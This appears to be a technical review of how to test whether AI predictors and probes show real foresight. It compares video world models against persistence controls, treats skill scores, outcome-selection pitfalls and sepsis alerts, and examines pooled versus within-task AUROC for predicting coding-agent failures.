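| V-JEPA 2 ViT-H | 0.437 | 0.396 | +0.041 |
| V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | 0.424 | 0.396 | +0.028 |
| LeWM | 0.201 | 0.208 | −0.007 |
| DINO-WM | 0.136 | 0.315 | −0.179 |

None of the 95% intervals for the differences includes zero. Copying achieves nearly all of V-JEPA 2's accuracy, so although that accuracy is more than four times chance, it is not strong evidence of prediction. V-JEPA 2.1's accuracy is 0.31 higher than V-JEPA 2 ViT-L's. Based on the controls, about 0.05 of that comes from a better encoder and the other 0.26 from a better predictor.

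The 0.041 for ViT-H is harder to interpret than the other figures because its control uses the encoder of the smaller ViT-L. Part of it may come from ViT-H's larger encoder.

### A constant gap and a falling skill score

The horizon in this study is the length of the continuation, which starts as soon as the clip ends. A 4-second horizon covers all of the next four seconds, not just the moment four seconds away. Buizza and Leutbecher date an average by the middle of its period, which would make the longest horizon here 2 seconds instead of 4.

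The skill scores below use the formula for accuracy, with the control as the reference.

| Horizon | V-JEPA 2.1 | Control | Gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.824 | 0.554 | 0.270 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 s | 0.781 | 0.484 | 0.297 | 0.58 |
| 2 s | 0.719 | 0.409 | 0.310 | 0.52 |
| 2.5 s | 0.679 | 0.373 | 0.306 | 0.49 |
| 3 s | 0.638 | 0.344 | 0.294 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 s | 0.603 | 0.324 | 0.279 | 0.41 |
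| 4 s | 0.590 | 0.308 | 0.282 | 0.41 |

The control remains far above the chance rate of 0.091 even at 4 seconds, so persistence is the stronger reference at all these horizons.

Maheshwari concludes from the gap in errors between the control and the full model that the predictor's contribution is roughly constant. The skill score, which is the share of the control's errors that the predictor removes, falls by a third. In 100 trials with a 1-second horizon, the control makes about 45 errors and the full model about 18, a difference of 27. With a 4-second horizon, the control makes about 69 and the full model about 41, a difference of 28. Both findings are correct, because the predictor prevents about the same number of errors at each horizon, but the control makes more errors at 4 seconds, so the share removed drops from 61% to 41%.

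The gap is the better measure of how many more correct answers the predictor will provide. But a constant gap is misleading about how well the model predicts, because a perfect predictor's gap would be 0.446 at 1 second and 0.692 at 4 seconds.

But the falling skill score doesn't prove the predictor gets worse. The score is calculated as if perfect accuracy were possible, and four seconds of housework may be harder for anyone to predict than one second. Maheshwari suggests testing people on the same trials to find out, and calls their accuracy the most important quantity the study does not yet measure.

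V-JEPA 2.1 has positive skill at every horizon in the table, so its skill horizon is at least 4 seconds. The study could not extend the main comparison much further, because the predictor was built for clips and continuations that total at most 8 seconds. When Maheshwari tried longer totals, the gap fell from 0.277 at 6–8 seconds to 0.052 at 8–11 seconds and −0.137 at 11–14 seconds. This drop marks the end of the range the predictor was trained on, so it is not evidence that predictability ends there.

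### An average that hides a loss

V-JEPA 2 ViT-L has a very different curve.

| Horizon | Trials | V-JEPA 2 ViT-L | Control | Gap | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7,510 | 0.452 | 0.500 | −0.048 | −0.10 |
| 1.5 s | 5,312 | 0.447 | 0.433 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| 2 s | 5,383 | 0.420 | 0.366 | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| 2.5 s | 3,298 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.11 |
| 3 s | 3,305 | 0.388 | 0.297 | 0.091 | 0.13 |
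| 3.5 s | 1,088 | 0.364 | 0.269 | 0.095 | 0.13 |
| 4 s | 1,104 | 0.361 | 0.258 | 0.103 | 0.14 |

At 1 second, the model would do better by copying the last second than by using its predictor, because the next second usually looks so similar that the predictor's errors outweigh what it adds. Copying gets worse quickly as the horizon grows, while the full model gets worse slowly, so the predictor is clearly useful by 2 seconds.

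The overall gap of 0.028 doesn't show this pattern, and it depends heavily on how many trials have each horizon. More than a quarter of the trials have a 1-second horizon. If the study had tested only horizons up to 2 seconds, the average gap would have been almost exactly zero. If every horizon had counted equally, it would have been 0.055, about twice the published figure.

A skill horizon alone would also hide the pattern. By the earlier definition, ViT-L and V-JEPA 2.1 both have a skill horizon of at least 4 seconds. The range of horizons with positive skill is more informative because it would show that ViT-L has no positive skill at 1 second.

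The mix of clips behind these curves also changes with the horizon. The results at 1 second combine clips of seven lengths, from 1 to 7 seconds, while those at 4 seconds come only from 4-second clips. The false candidates from before the clip extend only up to its start, so a longer clip puts them further from its end and can make them easier to reject by copying.

The effect of clip length is large enough to reverse the result. At a 1-second horizon, ViT-L beats its control by 0.047 when the clip lasts 1 second and loses by 0.104 when it lasts 7. V-JEPA 2.1's gap at the same horizon shrinks from 0.401 to 0.222. Maheshwari warns against interpreting the effect of clip length for this reason, but the mix of lengths also changes along the horizon curves. Only the 4-second clips occur at all seven horizons, with about 1,090 trials at each. A curve for those clips alone would separate the effect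 of horizon from that of clip length. Maheshwari plans to release the results of individual trials, which will let anyone draw it.

### How far the test reaches

No one in these videos carries out actions chosen by the model, so the results are weak evidence about whether a predictor would help a robot. The problem is greatest for DINO-WM and LeWM, which were trained to predict the consequences of actions in a simulated block-pushing task. Household video contains no such actions, so Maheshwari supplied zeros instead. The zeros affect only the full models, because the controls never use actions, and Maheshwari therefore treats the size of the full models' losses as illustrative. DINO-WM is still a useful warning, because its accuracy of 0.136 is above chance even though its predictor lowers it.

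A test with real actions suggests that LeWM's poor result is weak evidence about the model. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) trained LeWM and two other world models on three simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They gave each model a starting point and the recorded actions, then compared its predicted features with those of the actual observations at each horizon. Their score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average over all episodes, so it is a skill score against the base rate. On the pole task, LeWM scored 0.97 at 10 steps from images alone.

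Another model, TD-MPC2, scored 0.97 at 10 steps when given the exact physical state but only 0.30 when given images. Averaged over all three tasks, the scores from images fell towards those of persistence as the horizon grew. Models could still earn high rewards with poor predictions, so success at a task cannot replace a test of prediction. The persistence curve in this study is less closely matched than Maheshwari's control because it measures how well the physical state predicts itself, whereas the models are scored on their own features.

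Choosing among eleven candidates is also easier than generating the future. The model can choose correctly even when its predicted features are far from the true ones, as long as they are further from the other ten candidates. High accuracy shows that the model can locate the continuation in time, but not that it can predict what happens in it.

The choice of reference leaves the most room for doubt. Copying is the only form of persistence in the study, and it doesn't distinguish past from future. When the clip and its continuation each last 1 second, the second just before the clip is exactly as close in time as the second just after, so the control can only pick the more similar of the two. A predictor could gain a good deal merely by telling before from after, and V-JEPA 2.1's gap is largest for the shortest clips. The full models' wrong answers fell before and after the true continuation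 equally often. The same count for the controls would show how often they choose the second before the clip.

A stronger reference would be a small regression that predicts the continuation's features from the clip's, fitted on other videos with separate weights for each horizon. It could learn how scenes usually drift and continue simple movements, as the trend forecasts described earlier do. V-JEPA 2's average gain of 0.03 to 0.04 could easily disappear when measured against this regression. V-JEPA 2.1's gain of 0.291 is much larger, so some of it would probably remain.

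Such a regression would also be a probe. V-JEPA 2.1's predictor gets all its information about a particular clip from the encoder's features, so those features must already contain information about the continuation beyond its resemblance to the clip. V-JEPA 2's features may also contain such information, in a form that its predictor fails to use. Maheshwari's control measures what each predictor adds. Finding out what V-JEPA 2's features contain would require training a new forecaster on them and testing it on the same trials.

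## Testing predictions where the state changes

In the 60-step run from the first section, persistence at a horizon of 10 steps is wrong only at steps 20 to 29, just before the tests start passing, so a probe can improve on it only at those steps.

Suppose a probe repeats the present result up to step 26 and correctly forecasts a pass from step 27 on. It is right in 43 of 50 forecasts (86%), compared with 40 (80%) for persistence, because it forecasts the pass at three steps where persistence does not. If the result never changes in nine other runs of the same length, accuracy across all ten runs rises only from 98.0% to 98.6%.

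Small errors when the state stays the same can hide a probe's improvement over persistence when it changes. In the Brier example, the result changes in 10% of cases. If the probe's squared error is 0.01 higher than that of persistence in each of the other 90%, this cancels an improvement of 0.09 in each case where the result changes.

### Making the change the target

Researchers can avoid this dilution by training and scoring the probe on changes instead of future values. They can do this in at least four ways.

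| What the probe predicts | Target | Score | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a change will come | change within k steps, yes or no | Brier score or log loss, with hits and false alarms | how often changes occur, overall or at each step number |
| Its direction | rise, fall or no change | Brier score or log loss over the three outcomes | how often each outcome follows the present value |
| Its size | future value minus present value | mean squared error | zero, and a regression on the present value |
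| The waiting time | steps until the change or the end of the run | log loss at each step | a constant rate of change, or one for each step number |

When the target is whether the state will change, persistence always predicts no change, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe with a higher AUROC ranks moments better than persistence does, but it may do so using only the step number.

The Brier score is less affected. In the simplest version, the probe predicts whether the status will be different exactly k steps later. For a program that fails now, a forecast of 0.8 for "pass" is also a forecast of 0.8 for "change", with the same squared error, so the probe in the Brier example still scores 0.095. But the obvious reference is now a constant forecast of a 10% chance of change, which scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. That equals the score of damped persistence and is better than the probe's.

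In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, multiple-choice maths questions and then repeatedly told it to think again. They used probes on its hidden state to predict whether its answer would change on the next turn. The predicted probability of a change rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3 and stayed near there. When the prompt was "You are wrong", the predicted probability never exceeded 0.58.

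The test set had equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, but most answers in the experiment stayed the same, so these probabilities alone don't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm. Suppose a probe catches 89% of changes and wrongly flags 11% of unchanged answers. On the balanced test set, 89% of its alarms would be correct. If only one answer in ten changes, 1,000 turns would produce 89 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

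Predicting the direction of a change adds nothing to predicting the change itself when the target is a yes/no property, since a failing program can only change by starting to pass. Direction matters for targets such as the number of failing tests, which can rise or fall. The reference should then depend on the present value, because a program that already fails nearly every test can't get much worse.

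Dropping the "no change" outcome and scoring direction only where the state changed means using later information to choose which predictions to score. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) does something similar with stories. At the end of each event, its probes predict yes/no attributes of the next event, the one after it and so on, such as whether the event is social. Every target is therefore a new event, and the reference is how common each attribute was in the training stories. The study leaves out moments with too few events remaining. This is reasonable, because an event that never happens has no attributes, but the scores then apply only where another event is coming, which is known only from the rest of the story.

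### Predicting the difference in a robot's view

OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. Its vision component first converts each image into lists of numbers called embeddings. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict the average embedding of the image K steps later minus that of the present image. Predicting the next embedding itself would have been trivial, according to the paper, because it is so similar to the present one.

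The data came from 400 episodes in four sections of LIBERO, a set of robot tasks. The table shows the share of variance (R²) that the best probe explained on test data.

| Horizon | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 steps | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 10 steps | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 30 steps | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Molinari and colleagues explain that the distant future is easier to predict because differences over one step are mostly noise, while those over 30 steps contain more signal. But a probe's score can also rise with the horizon without any foresight. Damped persistence, which forecasts a return towards the average, has a skill of (1 − r)/2 against persistence, where r is the correlation between present and future values. When the target is the difference between those values, this skill equals the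 share of variance explained, which rises from 0.10 to 0.50 as the horizon grows and r falls from 0.8 to 0. Subtracting the present value therefore removes persistence from the target, but the present value can still predict part of the difference.

Molinari and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by also training probes on the present embedding as a second baseline. These probes can learn both the return to the average and the arm's usual movements. The best probes on the model's activations beat the best embedding probes in every section at every horizon, and most of the confidence intervals did not overlap. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the R² values themselves.

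This result still doesn't show that OpenVLA represents the future. Averaging the embeddings over all parts of the image can blur the positions of the arm and the objects. The model processed the parts of the image separately before the researchers averaged its activations, so the activations may describe the present scene better than the embeddings do. The researchers also split the data chronologically rather than by task, so the probes may have learned how tasks that recur in the test data usually unfold.

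In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, the activations sometimes did worse than the embeddings. Molinari and colleagues conclude that the model learns how scenes change over the course of training, but it could also be learning to describe the present better. Adding the exact positions of the arm and the objects to the baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

### Predicting the waiting time

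A forecast of the time until the state changes covers every horizon at once. Many runs end before any change occurs, and leaving them out would bias the sample toward early changes. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics for such data, counts these runs as having had no change up to their last step. It uses the hazard, the probability that the change comes at the next step if it has not come yet. The score is the log loss of these one-step forecasts.

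The simplest reference forecast uses a constant hazard h, the chance of a change at each step, estimated by dividing the number of changes by the number of steps at which one could have occurred. The chance of a change within k steps is 1 − (1 − h)^k, so a hazard of 2% gives an 18% chance of a change within the next 10 steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies a constant hazard to agents' failures, measuring time by how long a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

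A constant-rate forecast is too easy to beat if changes cluster at certain steps. Suppose no program passes before step 21, and each failing program then has a 5% chance of passing at each step until the runs end at step 40. Over the whole run, a failing program has an average chance of about 2% per step, so the constant-rate forecast of passing within the next 10 steps is 18% at both step 10 and step 20, when the correct figures are 0% and 40%. A probe that decoded only the step number would easily do better.

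*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a separate rate for each step. Its event is the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its episode, and its model is

log(h/(1 − h)) = α_t + X · β

where α_t is a constant for step t, X describes the experimental conditions and β contains their weights. To test a probe, researchers could add its output to X and see whether the log loss falls on new tasks.

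The fitted rates are a good reference, but they can misdescribe the agent. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 10% per step and the other half 1%. The overall hazard starts at 5.5% and falls to 2.2% after 20 steps, because most of the tasks still running are those with the 1% hazard. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that many of the declining failure rates reported for agents could come from such a mixture. Zhao also analysed repeated runs of the same tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found no model whose 95% interval showed a declining rate within tasks.

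### The forecaster's dilemma

Testing the probe only on the steps before a change would give the better score to the wrong forecaster, even though the evidence lies in those steps. Suppose a program fails at 1,000 moments, and 100 of these come shortly before a repair. A careful forecaster gives a 30% chance of repair at 200 of the moments, and a repair soon follows 60 of them. It gives a 5% chance at the other 800, and a repair soon follows 40 of them. An alarmist forecaster gives a 100% chance at every moment. The table shows their Brier scores.

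| Moments scored | Careful forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 before a repair | 0.655 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.900 |
| The 200 with a careful forecast of 30% | 0.210 | 0.700 |

The alarmist's forecasts contain no information, yet they are all correct on the moments before a repair. The careful forecaster's probabilities look poor on those moments, even though they are exactly right on average.

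Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named the problem after the position of experts whom the public judges only after a disaster. In their simulation, one forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about a random quantity, and another added 2.5 to each of the first one's forecasts. The first forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67, and the second's was 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the biased forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

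Selecting cases by their outcome makes a proper score improper, because a forecaster then does best by stating the probabilities that hold among the selected cases. If only moments before a repair are selected, the best forecast is always a 100% probability of repair. Lerch and colleagues found that this problem arises when outcomes are hard to predict. When the signal was strong enough, the better forecaster won even on the selected cases. Selection by outcome is therefore most likely to mislead at long horizons, where outcomes are harder to predict.

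### Aligning recordings to a later decision

In several neuroscience experiments on a related problem, people freely chose to press a left or right button while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers aligned the recordings to the moment of the decision and trained classifiers on the activity before it. The classifiers distinguished left from right choices with above-chance accuracy, using activity from several seconds before the participants were aware of deciding.

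*Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) showed that alignment can produce such a result from data with no predictive information. The paper simulated a walker who moves randomly left or right along a line, with a button and a light at each end. The walker presses a button on reaching it, but the light flashes only if the power is on. The power comes on so rarely that the walker goes from end to end many times between flashes, so the walker's position at a given moment doesn't help predict which light will flash next.

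They then extracted the steps before each flash, aligned them and trained a standard classifier on the walker's position. Its accuracy was 100% at the flash and above 50% several steps earlier. The accuracy rose earlier in larger rooms because the walker took longer to cross them. In a control simulation where the walker could jump to any position in one step, the accuracy stayed at 50% throughout.

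The classifier succeeds because anyone who knows that a light will flash in three steps can guess that the walker is already near it. Without alignment, nobody knows that a flash is coming. Rusconi and Valleriani give the example of a walker one step from the left wall when the power is always on. The chance that the left light flashes on the next step is 50%, but it rises to 100% if we know that some light will flash then.

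The simulation shows that a rise in accuracy before the event used to align the data is weak evidence of prediction. It doesn't prove that the brain studies found nothing, because real brain activity may build up towards a decision in a way that the random walk does not. A rise in a probe's accuracy over the last 20 steps before the tests first pass is also weak evidence, because slow-moving hidden states would produce it even if they contained no information about when the repair would come.

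Such choices can have a large effect, as hospital data show. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. A common method uses each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if the patient never developed it. With this method, the AUROC was 0.86, and there were 6 false alerts for every true one. When they instead evaluated the scores hour by hour and checked for sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

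Part of the drop may instead occur because the second method compares patients at the same hour of their stay, which removes the benefit of knowing that most sepsis begins early. The general problem also affects medical studies that compare patients with and without a disease. *Temporal bias in case-control design* warns that these studies can overemphasise signs that appear close to the outcome.

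### Choosing cases in advance

The remedy is to choose the cases using only what was known when the forecast was made. For a coding agent, these could be all moments when the program fails, or all moments when the agent has just opened a file that the bug report mentions. The chosen moments stay in the test even if the state does not change afterward. The comparison at a fixed present label, described for the coding agents, is safe because it selects cases by a label already known at the time of the forecast.

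Researchers may also select moments by the forecast itself, because it is known in advance. The last row of the table on the careful forecaster and the alarmist shows the result of selecting this way, and the careful forecaster scores better. For example, checking all the moments when a probe gave a 30% chance of change is a fair test of whether 30% was right.

Results should include false alarms as well as hits. If the careful forecaster raises an alarm at every forecast of 30%, the hit rate is 60/100, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 140/900, or about 16%. The alarmist has 100% for both. The share of alarms that are false, 140 of 200 for the careful forecaster, is also useful because when changes are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low.

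A plot aligned to the change can still help describe a probe's behaviour, but it needs a second curve for comparison. This curve covers all moments that looked the same in advance, for example those at the same step with the same test result, whether or not a change followed. If the probe's output rises as much on the second curve, the rise is not a sign that a change is coming.

### An El Niño benchmark with a score for extremes

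*SciExam for ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, combines a persistence-based score with selection by outcome. It gave twelve agent systems six hours each to build a small model of El Niño from observations for 1980–2014. Hidden graders then tested the models, partly on forecasts for 2015–2024. Six of the models scored higher overall than a published model, which scored 0.378. The best, built by Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.515.

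The forecasts cover two regions of the Pacific, 1 to 12 months ahead. Of the forecast score, 70% is a skill score against persistence, based on root-mean-square errors, with negative values set to zero. The other 30% is the same kind of score, computed only for target months when the observed temperature was more than one standard deviation from normal. This second part makes up 12% of a model's overall score.

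Scoring forecasts only on months that turned out to be extreme penalises sensible caution, although it makes sense to give strong events extra weight because they do the most damage. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve and the present temperature has a correlation of 0.5 with the target month's. Damped persistence then forecasts half the present departure from normal. Its root-mean-square error is 13% lower than that of persistence over all months, but 8% higher over the extreme months. To minimise the error in those extreme months, a forecaster would have to forecast 91% of the present departure instead of half.

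The effect on the ranking is probably small. The extreme months have little weight, and both warm and cold extremes count, so always forecasting warmth would not help. The agents did not know the formulas, so they could not have exaggerated their forecasts on purpose. The graders and the final models are public, so anyone can check whether the ranking changes without the extreme months.

A better version would select forecasts that start from an extreme month, since the starting temperature is known in advance. The benchmark could also use the threshold-weighted scores that Lerch and colleagues discuss. For every case, these scores compare the forecast probability of exceeding each high temperature with what happened, so a false alarm still worsens the score. In their simulation, such a score ranked the informed forecaster ahead of the biased one again (0.018 against 0.575). These scores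 need probabilities, which could be estimated from the 50 simulations that Zhang and colleagues already run for each forecast. The benchmark currently scores only the average of those simulations.

The choice of persistence as the reference may matter more. At a lead time where the present is unrelated to the future, always forecasting normal conditions has a skill of 0.29 on this scale. The three top-ranked models had forecast scores between 0.27 and 0.31, so part of their apparent skill may come from drifting back to normal. But the forecasts from Claude Fable 5.1's model had a higher correlation with the observations than persistence did at all twelve lead times. Shrinking a persistence forecast towards normal could not achieve this, because it leaves the correlation unchanged.

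## Separating foresight from task difficulty

A probe can score well by recognising which bugs the agent usually fixes, even if it detects nothing about the individual run. Weather forecasters had the same problem when they combined forecasts for places with different climates.

### Two islands with different climates

Hamill and Juras imagine a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +α on the warm island and −α on the cold one. The best possible forecast is therefore the local climate.

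Suppose α is 1 and the event is a temperature above zero. This happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the forecasters on each island give their own island's percentage every day.

| | Warm island | Cold island | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the event occurs | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
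| Brier skill | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

On each island, the forecast is that island's base rate, so it has no skill. Combining the islands makes the base rate 50%, and the same forecasts then seem to remove nearly half the error of forecasting 50% every day. The AUROC rises because every warm-island day gets a higher forecast than every cold-island day, and most days above zero are on the warm island. If α were 2, the AUROC would be 0.98, even though the weather would be no easier to predict.

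Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in 25 winters of real US forecasts of days with more than 5 mm of rain or snow. They used the equitable threat score, which should be 0 for random yes/no forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The score was about 0.415 with all locations combined, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations by how often the event occurred, scored each group separately and averaged the results.

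They recommend either such separate scores or an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. They also advise checking that a forecast of the local climate scores zero before trusting any other score.

With agents, tasks take the place of islands. One event that would be about equally common on every task is a run ending with fewer failing tests than that task's median run. We can't adjust whether the program passes all its tests in this way, so for that outcome we have to compare runs of the same task with each other.

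### Same-task and cross-task pairs

EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues did this for several large collections of agent runs in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026). They predict whether a run ends in failure, so failures are the positive cases.

They illustrate the problem with two bugs in the web framework Django. The same model attempted each bug ten times, fixing one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and gives every attempt at the easy bug a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard bug 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and it ties on the 18 pairs from the same bug. Its AUROC is therefore 0.90 overall, although it is exactly 0.5 for either bug alone.

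In general,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. (The other pairs can also differ in the model, if the collection includes several.) In the Django example w is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. Across the study's main collections it is at most 0.07%, so more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks or models. With w at 0.07%, raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1 and leaving all other rankings alone would increase the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004.

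A probe that detects when a run is going wrong would also rank many cross-task pairs correctly. A high pooled AUROC is therefore equally compatible with foresight and with recognising the task.

The largest collection has 80,036 runs of SWE-agent, a framework for coding agents, with three Llama 3 models. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared a predictor based on a run's visible behaviour so far with a "difficulty oracle". For the pooled score, the oracle assigns each run the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task.

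| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour, first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour, first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour, first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |

Someone who saw only the pooled column would choose the oracle to monitor running agents, even though it cannot distinguish between attempts at the same task.

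The oracle is an upper benchmark because it uses the results of other attempts. Predictors that had only the bug report and the repository name reached a pooled AUROC of about 0.60 on this collection and 0.62 on another. But EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier predictor based on fixed properties of the task, which reached 0.841 on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. How much a probe can gain from difficulty evidently depends on the tasks and on how well the probe measures their difficulty.

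A skill score leads to a similar conclusion. On LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains and 17 models, a forecast based on the other attempts at the same task had a Brier score of 0.103. Adding features of the complete current run left the score at 0.103, so the features added about zero skill over the task's own base rate. However, they raised the pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, which suggests that the run contained some information about the ranking that the fitted probabilities did not use well.

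### Why the model must be the same too

Public leaderboards usually have one run per model and task, so comparing runs within a task means comparing different models. A predictor can then do well by detecting which model is stronger.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, examined such data for seven models on SWE-bench Verified. Within a task, knowing only which model produced the run gave an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors trained on the text of the run's first 20 steps reached 0.60–0.61. These predictors were not given the model's name, but their scores largely matched the models' overall ranking. Their AUROC was 0.68–0.69 when the stronger model succeeded and the weaker failed, but 0.42, worse than guessing, when the weaker succeeded and the stronger failed. A predictor that used evidence of how the run was going should exceed 0.5 in both cases.

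After Shi and Assunção controlled for task difficulty and model, adding any of their 18 predictors changed the pooled AUROC by an amount statistically equivalent to zero. Their predictors used text rather than hidden states, but a probe trained on several models' runs could also exploit differences in difficulty and model.

### Hidden states in the first ten turns

Silva and colleagues scored their probes on moments from many tasks together, but EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues used repeated runs to test hidden states within individual tasks. They cut the SWE-bench Verified runs after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, took the last token's hidden state at four layers, and trained linear probes to predict whether the run would fail.

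The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. After correction for the number of tests, no combination of layer and turn was significant for Laguna-XS.2, and one was significant for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with an AUROC of 0.551. These results rule out a strong signal, but there could still be a weak one.

The study's three-input baseline, which measures only the length of the run so far, had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna-XS.2 probe at every cut, by 0.071 after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Within tasks, the baseline scored only 0.502–0.503. One likely reason is that after one turn, much of the text is the bug report and instructions, so the token count mainly reflects the task.

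The probes lost to this baseline, which is also a reason to be cautious about their low within-task scores. Hidden states encode length almost perfectly, so a better-trained probe should have been able to match the baseline. A probe with 2,048 weights can easily miss a weak signal. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues showed that their procedure recovers a planted feature that reveals the outcome, but such a feature is much easier to find than a faint sign of trouble. Training on these labels also favored learning task difficulty, because outcomes vary mostly between tasks.

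For the SWE-agent collection, the study trained a predictor on visible behaviour specifically to rank runs of the same task. Its AUROC was still only 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five, so training directly for the within-task comparison helped a little, at least with those inputs.

These results do not rule out the shorter programming horizon that the coding-agent data suggested. The median Laguna-XS.2 run on this benchmark has 55 steps, so even the latest cut is typically about 45 steps before the end. At that distance, Silva and colleagues' own AUROC for the tests was close to 0.52. In Cim and colleagues' runs with other models or frameworks, the first correct program typically appeared after step 20. At turn 10, the agent has often not chosen a repair, so its hidden state can hardly encode whether that repair will work.

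The near-chance scores are evidence against the idea that an agent's hidden states reveal from the start how the run will end. The test is fairly clean because the program has usually not changed by turn 10, so runs of the same task have nearly the same present state at each cut. A test of foresight over 5 or 10 steps would need later cuts, with the next edit's result as the target.

Some evidence suggests that later cuts would show more. In the SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUROC from visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. That comparison used only runs that lasted at least ten turns, so the rise isn't due to short runs dropping out. On Silva and colleagues' runs, the AUROC from behaviour reached 0.656, but only with the complete run.

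Failures of weaker models were also easier to predict. After ten turns, the within-task AUROC was 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, AUROC correlated with capability at −0.66, and the weakest model's AUROC was 0.832. On the SWE-rebench collection, with the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, AUROC stayed near 0.5 from turn 2 to turn 20. Weak models may get stuck early and obviously, while strong ones may fail after runs that look like their successful ones. The models differ in more than capability, so this is only an association.

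### Checkpoints that reveal the length of the run

Some studies test their predictors after a fixed fraction of the run, such as 25%. Suppose successful runs last 40 steps and failed runs last 80. The 25% checkpoint includes 10 steps of a successful run and 20 of a failed one. A predictor could be right every time just by counting steps, even if the two runs were identical up to step 10. Nobody could use this predictor during a run, because the final length is unknown until the run ends.

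In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) summarise runs as movements among a small set of states, one for each type of action, and predict failure from statistics about these states. On complete SWE-agent runs, their method had an AUROC of 0.799. Given only the first half of each run, it retained 92% of its full-run score. They argue that the method captures more than run length, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.659 on complete runs.

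EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and got 0.806 on complete runs, so their version is probably close to the original. It scored 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn with about as many turns visible and 0.571 at a fixed token count. The run's final length alone scored 0.614. Most of the 25% checkpoint's lead over the fixed ones therefore seems to come from run length.

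Comparing runs of the same task would not remove this leak if its failed runs also tend to be longer. The checkpoint has to be a number of turns or tokens that an observer could count while the agent is working.

### The same confound in reasoning traces

A simpler version of the question arises with language models that reason at length before answering a maths problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed an earlier experiment in which a probe on the first few tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct. The reconstruction used public data from a 7-billion-parameter model that attempted each of 128 problems 256 times.

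After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 in the original experiment. Bulut also scored the same probe separately within each of 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. The average AUROC within a problem was 0.496, with a 95% interval of 0.466 to 0.527, and the average stayed near chance at all ten points tested up to token 512.

The pooled score also fell as the reasoning went on, to 0.586 at token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32. If the probe had detected how the attempt was going, its score should have risen. Bulut attributes the fall to a trace of the problem statement in the early hidden states, which fades as the model writes.

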